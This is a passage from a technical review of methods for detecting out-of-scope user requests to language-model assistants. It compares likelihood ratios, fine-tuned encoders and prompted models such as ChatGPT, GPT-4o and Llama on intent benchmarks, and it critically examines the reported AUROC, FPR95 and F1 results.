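A model fine-tuned on in-scope texts can approximate $p_{\text{in}}$. The difficulty is $p_{\text{out}}$, because developers do not know in advance what out-of-scope texts users will send. Zhang and colleagues point out that using the raw likelihood amounts to assuming that all possible texts are equally common outside the known classes, including random strings of characters. They instead let the pretrained model, before fine-tuning, stand in for all other human language. With $\theta$ for the pretrained weights and $\theta'$ for the fine-tuned ones, the score is

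$$S(x) = \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta'}(x)}, \qquad \log S(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\theta'}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

A high value means that fine-tuning made the text less probable, or raised its probability less than that of other texts. Anything that lowers a text's probability equally under both models, such as a rare name, cancels out.

The pretrained model's training data also includes a lot of in-scope text, but in theory this doesn't hurt detection. If a share $\pi$ of the model's distribution is in-scope text and the rest is out-of-scope, then $p_\theta / p_{\text{in}} = (1 - \pi)\, p_{\text{out}} / p_{\text{in}} + \pi$. This increases with the ideal ratio $p_{\text{out}} / p_{\text{in}}$, so both rank texts in the same order.

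The table continues the newsgroup example and adds two texts whose lengths are the other way round.

| Text | Tokens | Log-likelihood, pretrained | Log-likelihood, fine-tuned | log S | log S per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup post | 300 | −750 | −600 | −150 | −0.50 |
| One-sentence film review | 10 | −40 | −50 | +10 | +1.00 |
| Short newsgroup reply | 10 | −25 | −20 | −5 | −0.50 |
| Long film review | 300 | −765 | −750 | −15 | −0.05 |

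The ratio now separates the first two texts correctly, but it still depends on length. In the last row, fine-tuning on posts has made long informal English in general slightly more predictable. Across the review's 300 tokens, this small gain adds up to more than the short reply's gain, so the review appears more in-scope than the reply. Dividing by length fixes this case, but when Jin and colleagues tried it, AUROC rose on two of their datasets and fell on the other two.

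The lemma's guarantee depends on $p_{\text{out}}$ being right, and the approximation is worst under near shift. Many out-of-scope requests to a banking assistant are about banking, so they aren't a sample of all human language. Fine-tuning on balance queries could easily raise the log-probability of the out-of-scope "what is the balance on my bills" from −28 to −16, because almost all the words are familiar, while raising that of the in-scope "am I broke" only from −12 to −10. The log ratios are then −12 and −2, so the detector scores the valid request as more likely to be out of scope.

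Zhang and colleagues argue that the ratio needs almost no extra work, because many developers already have a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one. That holds only if the fine-tuned model has learned to generate in-scope texts. A LLaMA model trained to write the class name after each request, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments, never learns to predict the request itself, so the developer would have to fine-tune it a second time. With LoRA, the two models can share their original weights, but the detector still has to process each text twice.

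### Results with Llama 2

Earlier work built the ratio from much smaller models. *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (Gangal, Arora and colleagues, 2019) brought it to natural language from research on DNA sequences. For $p_{\text{out}}$, they trained a background model on in-scope text with random words replaced. Jin and colleagues argue that a model learns little from such scrambled text except sentence length, and they used an unmodified GPT-2 instead. Zhang and colleagues use the same ratio with Llama 2 and Mistral, fine-tuned with LoRA on in-scope texts without their labels.

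Both Llama 2 models reach an AUROC of 1.000 and an FPR95 of at most 0.1% on far shift, with 20 Newsgroups as the in-scope data and film reviews, news headlines and sentence pairs as the out-of-scope data. Frozen RoBERTa had already reached an AUROC of 0.990 or more on the same dataset pairs in Uppaal and colleagues' tests.

For near shift, Zhang and colleagues used the out-of-scope queries in ROSTD and CLINC150, and held out the SNIPS intents for weather and restaurant bookings. They also reran three earlier methods on their own data splits. One of these, the fine-tuned encoder with Mahalanobis distance from *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021), is the only method in the comparison that uses intent labels. The table gives AUROC and FPR95.

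| Detector | Labels | ROSTD | SNIPS | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, Llama-2-7B | no | 0.960 / 16.8% | 0.912 / 39.1% | 0.821 / 53.8% |
| Ratio with scrambled-text model, Gangal and colleagues | no | 0.981 / 7.7% | 0.955 / 19.2% | 0.883 / 46.3% |
| Jin and colleagues | no | 0.990 / 4.1% | 0.963 / 14.5% | 0.902 / 41.7% |
| Ratio, Mistral-7B | no | 0.992 / 3.3% | 0.987 / 8.7% | 0.913 / 39.9% |
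| Ratio, Llama-2-7B | no | 0.994 / 2.3% | 0.993 / 2.9% | 0.917 / 38.4% |
| Ratio, Llama-2-13B | no | 0.994 / 1.8% | 0.995 / 2.8% | 0.915 / 38.6% |
| Fine-tuned encoder, Podolskiy and colleagues | yes | 0.998 / 0.8% | 0.978 / 12.0% | 0.982 / 9.2% |

The ratio outperforms the raw likelihood in every comparison, and with Llama 2 it has the highest AUROC of the label-free methods on all three datasets. It also outperforms the encoder on SNIPS, where it makes about a quarter as many errors at the 95% threshold. On CLINC150 the encoder does much better, with an FPR95 of 9.2% against 38.4%. Zhang and colleagues do not specify the target class in their definition of FPR95, so 38.4% could be the share of out-of-scope queries that the ratio accepts or the share of valid requests that it rejects. Either rate would be too high for a working assistant.

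ROSTD is a weak test of near shift, because every ratio in the table scores at least 0.98 on it. Its out-of-scope sentences are mostly subjective, vague or emotional, and Jin and colleagues note that they differ a lot from the in-scope requests.

The SNIPS result comes from a single split, which hides the weather and restaurant intents. Podolskiy and colleagues found that scores drop sharply when one of two easily confused intents, finding a film screening and finding a creative work, is hidden and the other is known. Both are known in this split, so it avoids the hardest case. In Podolskiy and colleagues' tests with random splits, the encoder's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.019, which is larger than the ratio's lead of 0.015. Zhang and colleagues may have found a real advantage on SNIPS, but it would take several splits to show it.

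### What intent labels contribute

In the two best-known results on CLINC150, RoBERTa was trained on 15,000 queries labeled by intent, while Llama 2 was trained on the same queries without labels. The 0.065 gap in AUROC therefore doesn't show whether encoders are better than generative models at this task.

Much older models suggest that the labels matter a great deal. Podolskiy and colleagues trained several classifiers on CLINC150 with labels and measured these AUROCs:

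| Model trained with intent labels | Score | CLINC150 AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words (ignores word order) | softmax | 0.915 |
| Convolutional network on fixed word vectors | Mahalanobis | 0.952 |
| BERT-base | Mahalanobis | 0.973 |
| RoBERTa | softmax | 0.971 |
| RoBERTa | Mahalanobis | 0.984 |

A bag-of-words classifier thus performs about as well as the Llama-2-7B ratio (0.915 against 0.917). The two papers may have used slightly different data splits, but the difference is probably small because the encoder's AUROC is almost the same in both (0.984 and 0.982).

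When a large decoder-only model is trained on the labels, it only matches the encoder. In Cho and colleagues' tests, a fully fine-tuned GPT-J reached 0.984 on CLINC150, equal to Podolskiy and colleagues' own result for RoBERTa.

Podolskiy and colleagues explain the encoder's success by the shape of its embedding space after fine-tuning. Queries gather tightly around their class mean, with an average cosine of 0.96, and the means of different classes are nearly perpendicular. In-scope queries therefore take up only about 150 dimensions, one per class, of RoBERTa's 768 or 1,024. Out-of-scope queries also vary in the remaining dimensions, which Mahalanobis distance weights more heavily. The effect does not appear in RoBERTa without fine-tuning.

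Zhang and colleagues suggest a related reason why the encoder wins on CLINC150 but not on SNIPS. CLINC150 has 150 in-scope classes and their version of SNIPS has five, so labels carry much more information on CLINC150. This is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by repeating the CLINC150 comparison with fewer intents. The amount of training data may also contribute, because CLINC150 has only 100 training queries per intent while SNIPS has roughly 2,000, and a model that has to learn the distribution of whole sentences may need more examples of each kind.

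Jin and colleagues' experiments come closer to a test, because they trained DistilBERT, an encoder with 66 million parameters, both with and without labels. Their label-free method sorts the in-scope texts into clusters and pulls each text towards its cluster. It also uses contrastive learning to bring together two embeddings of the same sentence, which differ because the network randomly switches off some of its units on each pass. They score texts with a single Gaussian fitted to the embeddings. With labels, they fine-tune DistilBERT as a classifier and score texts by Mahalanobis distance. The table gives AUROC and FPR95, here the share of in-scope texts rejected when the detector catches 95% of the out-of-scope ones.

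| Dataset | GPT-2 Medium ratio, no labels | DistilBERT, no labels | DistilBERT, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 0.992 / 3.4% | 0.997 / 0.7% | 0.996 / 1.6% |
| SNIPS | 0.953 / 21.8% | 0.976 / 8.5% | 0.979 / 8.7% |
| Search snippets | 0.803 / 60.7% | 0.947 / 22.4% | 0.951 / 25.1% |
| StackOverflow titles | 0.798 / 61.6% | 0.837 / 36.8% | 0.920 / 20.0% |

Labels make almost no difference on the first three datasets, which have between 5 and 12 known classes. They help a lot on StackOverflow, which has short question titles in 20 topics, some of them hidden in each run. This fits the explanation based on the number of classes, but Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to StackOverflow topics being hard to find by clustering, and one dataset isn't enough to separate the two explanations. Their validation sets also contain out-of-scope texts, which may have helped in choosing the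 label-free encoder's settings.

A newer label-free method has the same difficulty on CLINC150. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, use the likelihood ratio as their main baseline for two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Their own detector doesn't fine-tune the language model. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal vectors down into a few active features from a large dictionary. For each text, they keep the ten strongest features at each layer. They count how often pairs of features occur in consecutive layers in the in-scope data, and use these counts to estimate the probability of each feature given one in the previous layer. For each two neighbouring layers, they average the negative log-probability over all 100 pairs of the text's active features, then average these scores over the layers.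 The result is high for texts whose transitions are rare in the in-scope data.

Shaheen and Mendelson describe the method as competitive with the ratio on SNIPS, ROSTD and a news dataset, but it does much worse on CLINC150 with the 2-billion-parameter model. They suggest that many of the 150 narrow intents share the same features. The CLINC150 result is independent evidence that the dataset is hard for detectors that treat all in-scope text as one class.

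### Model size and the earlier result with GPT-2

Jin and colleagues had already found that the likelihood ratio between a fine-tuned and a pretrained GPT-2 Medium performed worse than their small encoder on all four datasets. The largest gap was 0.144, on search snippets. On three of the datasets, the ratio was still the best or nearly the best of the likelihood scores they tried. Zhang and colleagues attribute the ratio's weaker performance than the encoder to GPT-2's small size and training data, and claim that the ratio overtakes contrastive learning as models grow.

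Their evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Their table has one row for Jin and colleagues, with no indication of whether it is the GPT-2 ratio or the contrastive encoder. On ROSTD that row has an AUROC of 0.990 and an FPR95 of 4.1%, closer to what Jin and colleagues reported for the ratio (0.992 and 3.4%) than for the encoder (0.997 and 0.7%). If the row is the ratio, the comparison doesn't show that Llama 2 beats the encoder. If it is the encoder, it did noticeably worse in the rerun than in the original paper, where its AUROC on ROSTD was higher than the Llama 2 ratio's 0.994.

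On either reading, model size has only a small effect on CLINC150. The model in the row for Jin and colleagues has an AUROC of 0.902 with at most a twentieth of Llama-2-7B's parameters, and Llama-2-7B scores 0.015 higher. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters then lowers AUROC by 0.002, well within the standard error of about 0.006 for the benchmark's usual 1,000 out-of-scope and 4,500 in-scope test queries. The larger model scores 0.002 higher on SNIPS and the same on ROSTD.

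A larger model could still help, since Zhang and colleagues tested nothing above 13 billion parameters, and in Liu and colleagues' frozen models the main near-shift gain came only at 65 billion. But a better approximation of all human language addresses only part of the problem, because hidden intents from the same domain are not a typical sample of human language. Training a large model on the labels, to generate requests for a given intent, might be more promising. Gangal and colleagues tried such generative classifiers with small models, and repeating that with Llama 2 on CLINC150 would make the comparison with RoBERTa much fairer.

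### Spam and out-of-domain questions

For spam detection, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 only on legitimate messages. When they also had spam for training, they fine-tuned a second copy on it and used that copy instead of the pretrained model, so the numerator estimates the real $p_{\text{out}}$. The table gives AUROC and FPR95 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Dataset | Likelihood, no spam seen | Ratio, no spam seen | Ratio, second copy trained on spam |
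|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-Spam emails | 0.552 / 93.4% | 0.967 / 17.4% | 0.998 / 0.8% |
| Enron emails | 0.721 / 79.8% | 0.991 / 4.3% | 0.999 / 0.1% |
| SpamAssassin emails | 0.964 / 9.6% | 0.960 / 29.6% | 0.998 / 0.5% |
| Text messages | 0.960 / 8.8% | 0.866 / 48.7% | 1.000 / 0.0% |

On the text messages, the ratio does much worse than the raw likelihood. Zhang and colleagues explain that spammers misspell words to get past filters, so their messages are not typical human language and the pretrained model gives them a low probability too. The SpamAssassin emails contain long technical headers, which cause a similar problem. The 13-billion-parameter model is worse than the smaller one on three of the four datasets without spam for training, and on text messages its AUROC falls to 0.810.

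Training the second copy on spam removes the problem, but then small classifiers do about as well. On the text messages, a support vector machine and a fine-tuned RoBERTa both reach 0.997.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to detect questions outside a specialised model's field, using versions of Llama 2 fine-tuned for mathematics and law. The ratio for the question alone often fails, so they had the fine-tuned model answer first, then computed the ratio for the answer, both on its own and given the question. They hoped that answers to out-of-field questions would be odd enough to spot easily. For example, their maths model answers "Are there nuclear power plants in the US?" with a calculation that ends in the number 30. The table shows AUROC for the 7-billion-parameter models.

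| In-scope questions | Out-of-scope questions | Question alone | Answer alone | Answer given question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 0.214 | 0.638 | 0.739 |
| Maths problems | BoolQ (yes or no) | 0.130 | 0.614 | 0.751 |
| Maths problems | PIQA (everyday physics) | 0.968 | 0.921 | 0.988 |
| Legal cases | SQuAD | 0.246 | 0.908 | 0.392 |
| Legal cases | BoolQ | 0.387 | 0.888 | 0.131 |
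| Legal cases | PIQA | 0.924 | 0.992 | 0.005 |

AUROCs of 0.130 and 0.214 mean that the ratio systematically ranks the maths problems as more likely to be out of scope than the general questions. Zhang and colleagues attribute this failure to the questions being short and uninformative, but an uninformative score would give an AUROC near 0.5.

They recommend the ratio for the answer alone as consistently the best. In their own results, it is best only for the legal model. The ratio for the answer given the question is better in all three maths tests but fails on law. The answer-only ratio is the safer choice if a developer can't test both, but it isn't reliable either. With the 13-billion-parameter maths model, grade-school maths problems as in-scope data and SQuAD as out-of-scope, its AUROC is 0.496, no better than guessing.

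## Asking a model directly whether a query is in scope

Likelihood ratios need a second, fine-tuned copy of the model, but a generative model that follows instructions can detect out-of-scope queries without further training. The developer writes the supported intents into the prompt, adds the user's request, and asks for the matching intent or the word "unknown". On near shift, models from 2023 did this far worse than fine-tuned encoders. Models from 2024 do much better, but on the hardest public dataset they beat a good encoder only when a small classifier first narrows the question to one intent.

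Wang and colleagues wrote two versions of the prompt. The zero-shot version gives the model its role, the names of the known intents, the reply format and the request. The few-shot version adds example requests in brackets after each intent name. Neither version includes an example of an out-of-scope request, so the model has to infer what "unknown" covers from the list alone.

Models sometimes reply with a label that isn't on the list of intents. In *Navigating the Unknown*, Sali and Toraman (2025) prevent this by presenting each intent as a *tool*, a function the model can call, and adding a "fallback" tool for everything else. The model must call a tool, so every reply is either a known intent or a rejection.

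### One operating point instead of a ranking

If a prompted model rejects 80% of the out-of-scope requests and 10% of the in-scope ones, those two rates are its *operating point*, and without a score to threshold it has no other. A distance score has a whole curve of such points, one for each threshold, and AUROC is the area under that curve. The single point leaves the area almost open. Let $r$ be the share of out-of-scope requests the model rejects and $a$ the share of in-scope requests it rejects. Recall can only rise as the threshold loosens, so any curve through the point satisfies

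$$r(1-a) \;\le\; \text{AUROC} \;\le\; 1 - a(1-r)$$

With $r = 0.8$ and $a = 0.1$, the AUROC could be anything from 0.72 to 0.98, so we can't compare a prompted model's result with the AUROCs of the LLaMA embeddings in earlier sections.

F1 scores can be compared, but it is easy to get the comparison wrong, as a small test in *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar, 2025) illustrates. The test uses conversations between several people and a receptionist robot in a hospital, with eight intents. It compares three prompted models from late 2023 to early 2025 with a BERT fine-tuned on ten examples per intent, which rejects a request when five training runs disagree too much. The reported percentages imply a test set of 133 in-scope and 27 out-of-scope requests.

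| System | Out-of-scope requests rejected (of 27) | In-scope requests rejected (of 133) | Out-of-scope F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ten examples per intent | 23 | 63 | 40.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 3 | 4 | 17.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1 | 4 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B (distilled) | 7 | 5 | 35.9 |

BERT has the best F1, but it rejects almost half of the in-scope requests. DeepSeek-R1 rejects very few in-scope requests but misses most of the out-of-scope ones. On the same team's larger corpus of television dialogue, BERT again has the best F1 of the four models (49.4, against 35.1 for DeepSeek-R1), but its in-scope accuracy is only 10.5%.

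F1 also depends on the share of out-of-scope requests in the test set. If that share is $\pi$, a system that rejects everything has a precision of $\pi$ and a recall of 1, so its F1 is $2\pi/(1+\pi)$. That is 67% when half the requests are out of scope and 89% when four fifths are. A detector with an F1 of 60% can therefore score lower than a system that rejects every request.

Developers can try using the probability of the label that a prompted model writes as a confidence score. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, did this for 41 models, but only on a dataset whose labels are one or two words long. With longer labels, the model more often writes text that isn't on the list of valid labels, and the probability is less informative about the label. Even with short labels, they call the measure approximate, because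 the model can also assign probability to text that isn't a valid label.

Another option is to use a score computed from the model's internal vectors instead of its reply. *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a linear classifier on one hidden layer of a frozen Llama-2-7B, using both in-scope and out-of-scope examples. On Banking77 with 38 known and 39 hidden intents, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.958, while cosine distance on the same model's embeddings reached 0.418. This gap overstates what the method would achieve with in-scope data alone, because the classifier was trained on out-of-scope text and cosine distance uses none.

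Li and colleagues also keep ranking apart from the choice of threshold. They take $M$ in-scope requests that played no part in training and set the threshold so that it rejects a share $\varepsilon$ of them. If future in-scope traffic resembles these requests, the chance of rejecting a valid one is at most

$$\varepsilon + \frac{1}{M+1}$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 5% and 99 requests, the bound is 6%. The developer of a prompted system has no such control and must reword the prompt and test again to reject fewer valid requests.

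### Models of 2023 against encoders with full training data

Wang and colleagues compared the March 2023 version of ChatGPT, given only the intent names, with encoders trained on all the in-scope data. One encoder, UniNL, learns to place requests with the same intent close together and scores a new request by its nearest neighbours in the training set. The table gives accuracy on known intents, out-of-scope recall and out-of-scope F1 as percentages.

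| Dataset | Intents known | ChatGPT, accuracy / recall / F1 | UniNL, accuracy / recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 25% | 73.2 / 39.1 / 55.2 | 78.6 / 93.0 / 93.0 |
| Banking77 | 50% | 71.3 / 22.2 / 33.8 | 84.7 / 78.2 / 81.2 |
| Banking77 | 75% | 62.9 / 15.6 / 22.0 | 81.8 / 85.7 / 73.3 |
| CLINC150 | 25% | 81.3 / 58.2 / 71.8 | 97.3 / 77.3 / 86.1 |
| CLINC150 | 50% | 82.4 / 37.3 / 51.4 | 95.8 / 80.0 / 85.8 |
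| CLINC150 | 75% | 74.8 / 33.2 / 41.7 | 93.8 / 84.0 / 82.7 |

When half of Banking77's intents were known, ChatGPT gave 78% of the hidden-intent requests a known intent or some other wrong label. Its recall on those requests was 56 points below UniNL's, and its accuracy on known intents was 13 points below. ChatGPT did better on CLINC150, where many hidden intents come from a different domain than most of the known ones.

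Because UniNL had all the training examples in that test and ChatGPT had none, Wang and colleagues ran a second test with up to five examples per intent in the prompt. The prompt length limited them to 40 known intents, and they used 20 hidden ones throughout. They don't name the dataset, but they plot the same results under the label "banking-50%", so it is almost certainly Banking77. The last column is the F1 of a system that rejects every query, which follows from the number of intents.

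| Known intents | ChatGPT recall with 0 / 1 / 3 / 5 examples | UniNL recall | ChatGPT F1, 5 examples | UniNL F1 | F1 if everything is rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72.6 / 88.5 / 83.3 / 88.9 | 90.9 | 92.9 | 92.6 | 88.9 |
| 10 | 51.7 / 76.8 / 72.8 / 79.5 | 89.1 | 86.2 | 88.3 | 80.0 |
| 20 | 48.5 / 62.4 / 71.1 / 65.8 | 87.9 | 76.3 | 81.9 | 66.7 |
| 30 | 30.6 / 54.4 / 52.6 / 47.6 | 78.1 | 61.9 | 76.6 | 57.1 |
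| 40 | 31.9 / 45.6 / 40.9 / 32.8 | 77.3 | 47.2 | 76.5 | 50.0 |

With five intents, ChatGPT and UniNL tie on F1, but four fifths of the test requests are out of scope, so both score only about four points above a system that rejects everything. With 40 intents, ChatGPT falls below that system, while UniNL stays well above it. Recall, which doesn't depend on the mix of requests, shows the same trend. With five examples per intent, ChatGPT's recall drops from 89% to 33% as the number of intents rises from five to 40, while UniNL's drops from 91% to 77%.

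Examples helped ChatGPT most with the known intents. At 40 intents, five examples each raised its in-scope accuracy from 67% to 87%, matching UniNL's. Out-of-scope recall rose from 32% to 46% with one example, then fell back to 33% with five. Wang and colleagues suspect that examples of known intents carry little information about the hidden ones and act as noise. Another explanation, which they didn't test, is that the examples make the model more likely to accept a query as in scope. With five examples per intent, the prompt contained 200 banking requests, all with known labels and none showing a rejection. Almost any new banking request will share words with one of them. That would raise accuracy on known intents and lower recall, as happened here.

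The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was better than ChatGPT at telling known intents apart but little better at rejecting out-of-scope requests. In a comparison of six models without examples, its out-of-scope F1 was 63.3, against 61.0 for ChatGPT and 57.0 for Llama-2-70B-Chat. ChatGPT's figures match its figures for 20 known intents without examples in the table above, so this test too is almost certainly on Banking77, with as many hidden intents as known ones. Rejecting everything would score 66.7. GPT-4's accuracy on known intents was 87.5%, against 74.8% for ChatGPT, while its recall on out-of-scope requests was 49.5%, against 48.5%. GPT-4's accuracy and recall are both multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 requests of each kind and a standard error of 3.5 points, so the difference in recall could easily be chance.

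### Requests that ChatGPT misjudged

Most of the errors came from what Wang and colleagues describe as a conflict between the model's general knowledge and the meanings that a particular system gives to its intents. For example, "Can you tell me if my topup has been cancelled?" has a hidden intent, but ChatGPT assigned it to the intent for charges on top-ups by bank transfer, apparently because a cancellation might be connected to a charge. It put another request about a cancelled top-up under "declined transfer", as if a top-up and a transfer were the same. A bank treats these as separate matters with separate replies, but the model can't learn that from a bare list of intent names.

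ChatGPT also rejected queries that were in scope. One was "How do I transfer funds from my American Express into my account?", which belongs to the known intent for supported cards and currencies. The rejection was reasonable, because the request mentions a transfer and the intent's name doesn't include the word. An encoder trained on labelled requests would have learned that customers who ask about American Express usually want to know whether the bank accepts it.

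When the prompt listed all 150 CLINC150 intents and the test included the dataset's own out-of-scope queries, ChatGPT answered about 8.5% of the requests with neither a listed intent nor "unknown". For example, it answered "math" to a question about how many prime numbers there are between 0 and 100. Wang and colleagues count such answers as failed tasks. A developer could instead treat any unlisted label as a rejection. That would have made "math" correct, but it would also reject valid requests whose intent the model had merely renamed.

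### GPT-4o on six near-shift datasets

Sali and Toraman repeated the experiment with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and tested only near shift. They used Banking77, CLINC150, a set of financial customer-service requests from a dialogue competition (DSTC Finance), and three sets from their company's applications in banking, insurance and telecoms. The company sets, named BIT3, have 58 to 88 intents each, with an average of only five to ten training examples per intent. Sali and Toraman hid half of the intents in every dataset.

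They compared ten methods. The baseline is a small, frozen sentence encoder with a trained classification network on top, and it rejects a request if no class probability reaches 0.9. Six methods prompt GPT-4o with zero, up to 10 or up to 45 examples per intent, and with either the full list of intents or only the five whose embeddings are closest to the request. The last three are hybrids, in which the baseline classifier picks one known intent and GPT-4o answers yes or no to whether the request belongs to it. The table gives out-of-scope F1.

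| Method | Banking77 | CLINC150 | DSTC Finance | BIT3 banking | BIT3 insurance | BIT3 telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder with threshold | 61.1 | 70.4 | 84.2 | 79.1 | 79.4 | 79.1 |
| No examples | 71.6 | 84.5 | 90.4 | 77.5 | 80.3 | 85.4 |
| No examples, five nearest intents | 67.0 | 78.7 | 90.4 | 77.9 | 79.2 | 84.2 |
| 10 examples | 68.9 | 90.6 | 94.5 | 86.9 | 80.3 | 81.3 |
| 10 examples, five nearest intents | 71.6 | 90.9 | 94.8 | 85.7 | 85.9 | 83.2 |
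| 45 examples | 68.8 | 90.2 | 95.0 | 87.5 | 81.3 | 81.0 |
| 45 examples, five nearest intents | 70.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 | 87.0 | 86.5 | 82.7 |
| Hybrid, balanced prompt | 75.0 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 86.6 | 84.0 | 87.6 |
| Hybrid, strict prompt | 85.9 | 93.6 | 94.0 | 85.9 | 84.3 | 87.4 |
| Hybrid, contrastive prompt | 80.2 | 95.7 | 94.7 | 88.5 | 88.5 | 88.3 |

Without examples, GPT-4o reaches an F1 of 71.6 on Banking77 in Sali and Toraman's test, compared with 33.8 for ChatGPT in Wang and colleagues' test with half the intents known. The two tests use different prompts and hidden intents, and Sali and Toraman used only ten test requests per intent, but a 38-point gap is too large for these differences to explain fully, so the model generation also matters.

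Sali and Toraman write that their results surpass earlier studies, but on Banking77 that holds only for the hybrid with the strict prompt. UniNL had an F1 of 81.2 in Wang and colleagues' test, also with half the intents known, and the best of the BERT-based methods that Rashwan and colleagues compared with their own system had 81.9. Without a classifier in front, GPT-4o never gets above 71.6. Sali and Toraman's baseline is much weaker than these encoders because they trained only the layers on top of it. (Its reported F1 and recall on Banking77 are also inconsistent, since a recall of 42.5% allows an F1 of at most 59.6.) On CLINC150, GPT-4o with examples does about as well as the best encoder in Wang and colleagues' comparison (92.0), and the hybrids do better.

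As with ChatGPT, adding examples to the prompt tended to lower out-of-scope recall. On Banking77, ten examples per intent raised GPT-4o's F1 on known intents from 77.2 to 90.6 but lowered its out-of-scope recall from 66% to 55%. Recall fell on four of the six datasets, including all three company datasets, even though Sali and Toraman's few-shot prompt, unlike Wang and colleagues', includes a few invented out-of-scope requests. Shortening the list to the five nearest intents lowered recall on all six datasets, by up to 8 points, when the prompt had only intent names, but raised it on all six, by up to 12 points, when the prompt had examples. Sali and Toraman leave the reason open, but five similar names probably all seem plausible to the model unless it also has examples to compare the query with.

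### Checking one intent at a time

In the hybrid method, GPT-4o checks a query against one intent instead of searching a list. On Banking77, this cuts the prompt from as many as 1,710 example requests (38 intents with up to 45 each) to at most 45. The contrastive version adds examples from the classifier's second and third choices, presented as requests that do *not* belong to the intent. For example, when deciding whether "please terminate my credit card" is a cancellation, the model would also see requests about card balances and limits.

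The wording of the yes-or-no question shifts the operating point considerably. The strict prompt tells the model to pay attention to subtle differences and gives booking a cab as an example of a request that doesn't fit the intent of booking a flight. On Banking77, replacing the balanced prompt with the strict one raises recall from 63% to 84% and lowers F1 on the known intents from 93.0 to 89.7. On CLINC150, recall rises by 2.6 points and F1 on the known intents falls by 5.3, and on DSTC Finance the loss is also larger than the gain. Sali and Toraman describe the loss as similar to the gain or smaller, which doesn't hold for these last two datasets.

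The small classifier also limits the hybrid's accuracy. If it picks the wrong known intent for a valid request, GPT-4o can at best reject that intent, and the system then rejects a request it should have served. GPT-4o also checks every request, even when the classifier is almost certain. Sending it only the uncertain ones, as in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025), would avoid most of these calls.

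Sali and Toraman ran four of the methods with two other models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B. The cells show out-of-scope F1 on CLINC150, then on the insurance requests.

| Method | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 83.9 / 80.1 | 67.3 / 61.5 | 66.7 / 58.0 |
| 10 examples | 90.6 / 80.3 | 87.9 / 74.1 | 69.9 / 68.9 |
| Hybrid, balanced | 96.2 / 84.0 | 95.4 / 84.7 | 95.4 / 81.0 |
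| Hybrid, contrastive | 95.7 / 88.5 | 95.3 / 85.6 | 95.4 / 84.9 |

On CLINC150, the gap between GPT-4o and Llama is 17 points when the model has to search the whole list of intents by name, and less than one point when it has to check a single intent. A stronger model therefore helps mainly with searching the long list, which the classifier makes unnecessary. Sali and Toraman see the results as support for the claim that detection improves with scale. That is hard to establish here, because Google and OpenAI have not published the sizes of their models and the three models also differ in training. Sali and Toraman acknowledge that it would take a comparison within one model family.

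They also varied the number of known intents, keeping a quarter of each dataset's intents hidden. The table shows GPT-4o's out-of-scope recall.

| Method | CLINC150 with 37 / 74 / 112 known | BIT3 insurance with 17 / 33 / 51 known |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 87.4 / 82.1 / 78.7 | 89.9 / 82.5 / 81.9 |
| 10 examples | 91.0 / 86.8 / 78.1 | 87.9 / 80.0 / 63.7 |
| Hybrid, balanced | 97.9 / 96.6 / 94.9 | 88.1 / 79.1 / 82.3 |
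| Hybrid, contrastive | 96.8 / 95.7 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 91.0 / 93.4 |

GPT-4o loses recall as the list of intents grows, which agrees with the finding in *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (2024) that detection worsens with the number and scope of the intents. The hybrids lose much less on CLINC150, and the contrastive one loses nothing on the insurance requests. ChatGPT's F1 fell by about 50 points between 5 and 40 intents on Banking77, while GPT-4o's fell by about 6 between 37 and 112 on CLINC150. Sali and Toraman conclude that current models handle long lists far better than ChatGPT did, but the first list grew eightfold and the second threefold, and the intents in CLINC150 are easier to tell apart. They left Banking77 out of this experiment. On the insurance requests, the few-shot prompt lost 24 points of recall between 17 and 51 intents, so long lists still reduce recall when the intents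 are similar.

### Explicit and implicit questions

Rewording a prompt can change a model's recall on the same task. Wang and colleagues tried five prompts on Llama-2-70B-Chat, and recall ranged from 28% to 49%. Asking the model to give its reasons before the answer lowered recall from 49% to 42%.

*Prompting for the Unknown* (Grote, Hariharan and Weinhardt, Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences, 2026) systematically compares two kinds of prompt. An *implicit* prompt asks which class a request belongs to and tells the model to answer "unknown" if unsure. An *explicit* prompt asks only whether the request is an outlier that differs in its intent, so a second prompt is needed to find the intent. Both contain the five known examples most similar to the request, and each has versions with and without five further examples from unknown classes.

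Grote and colleagues ran these prompts on Banking77, CLINC150 and HWU64, a set of 11,106 voice-assistant requests with 64 intents. The models were Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Phi-4 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, all released between mid-2024 and early 2025. With a fifth of the intents hidden, the implicit prompts had higher precision in almost every run, and the explicit prompt without unknown examples had the highest recall and F1. Grote and colleagues suggest that asking about outliers biases the model towards finding one, whereas "unknown" in the implicit prompt is just one more class. They say that adding unknown examples to the explicit prompt improves recall and F1, but they also report that the explicit prompt without them has the best recall and F1. The effect sizes they list support the second statement.

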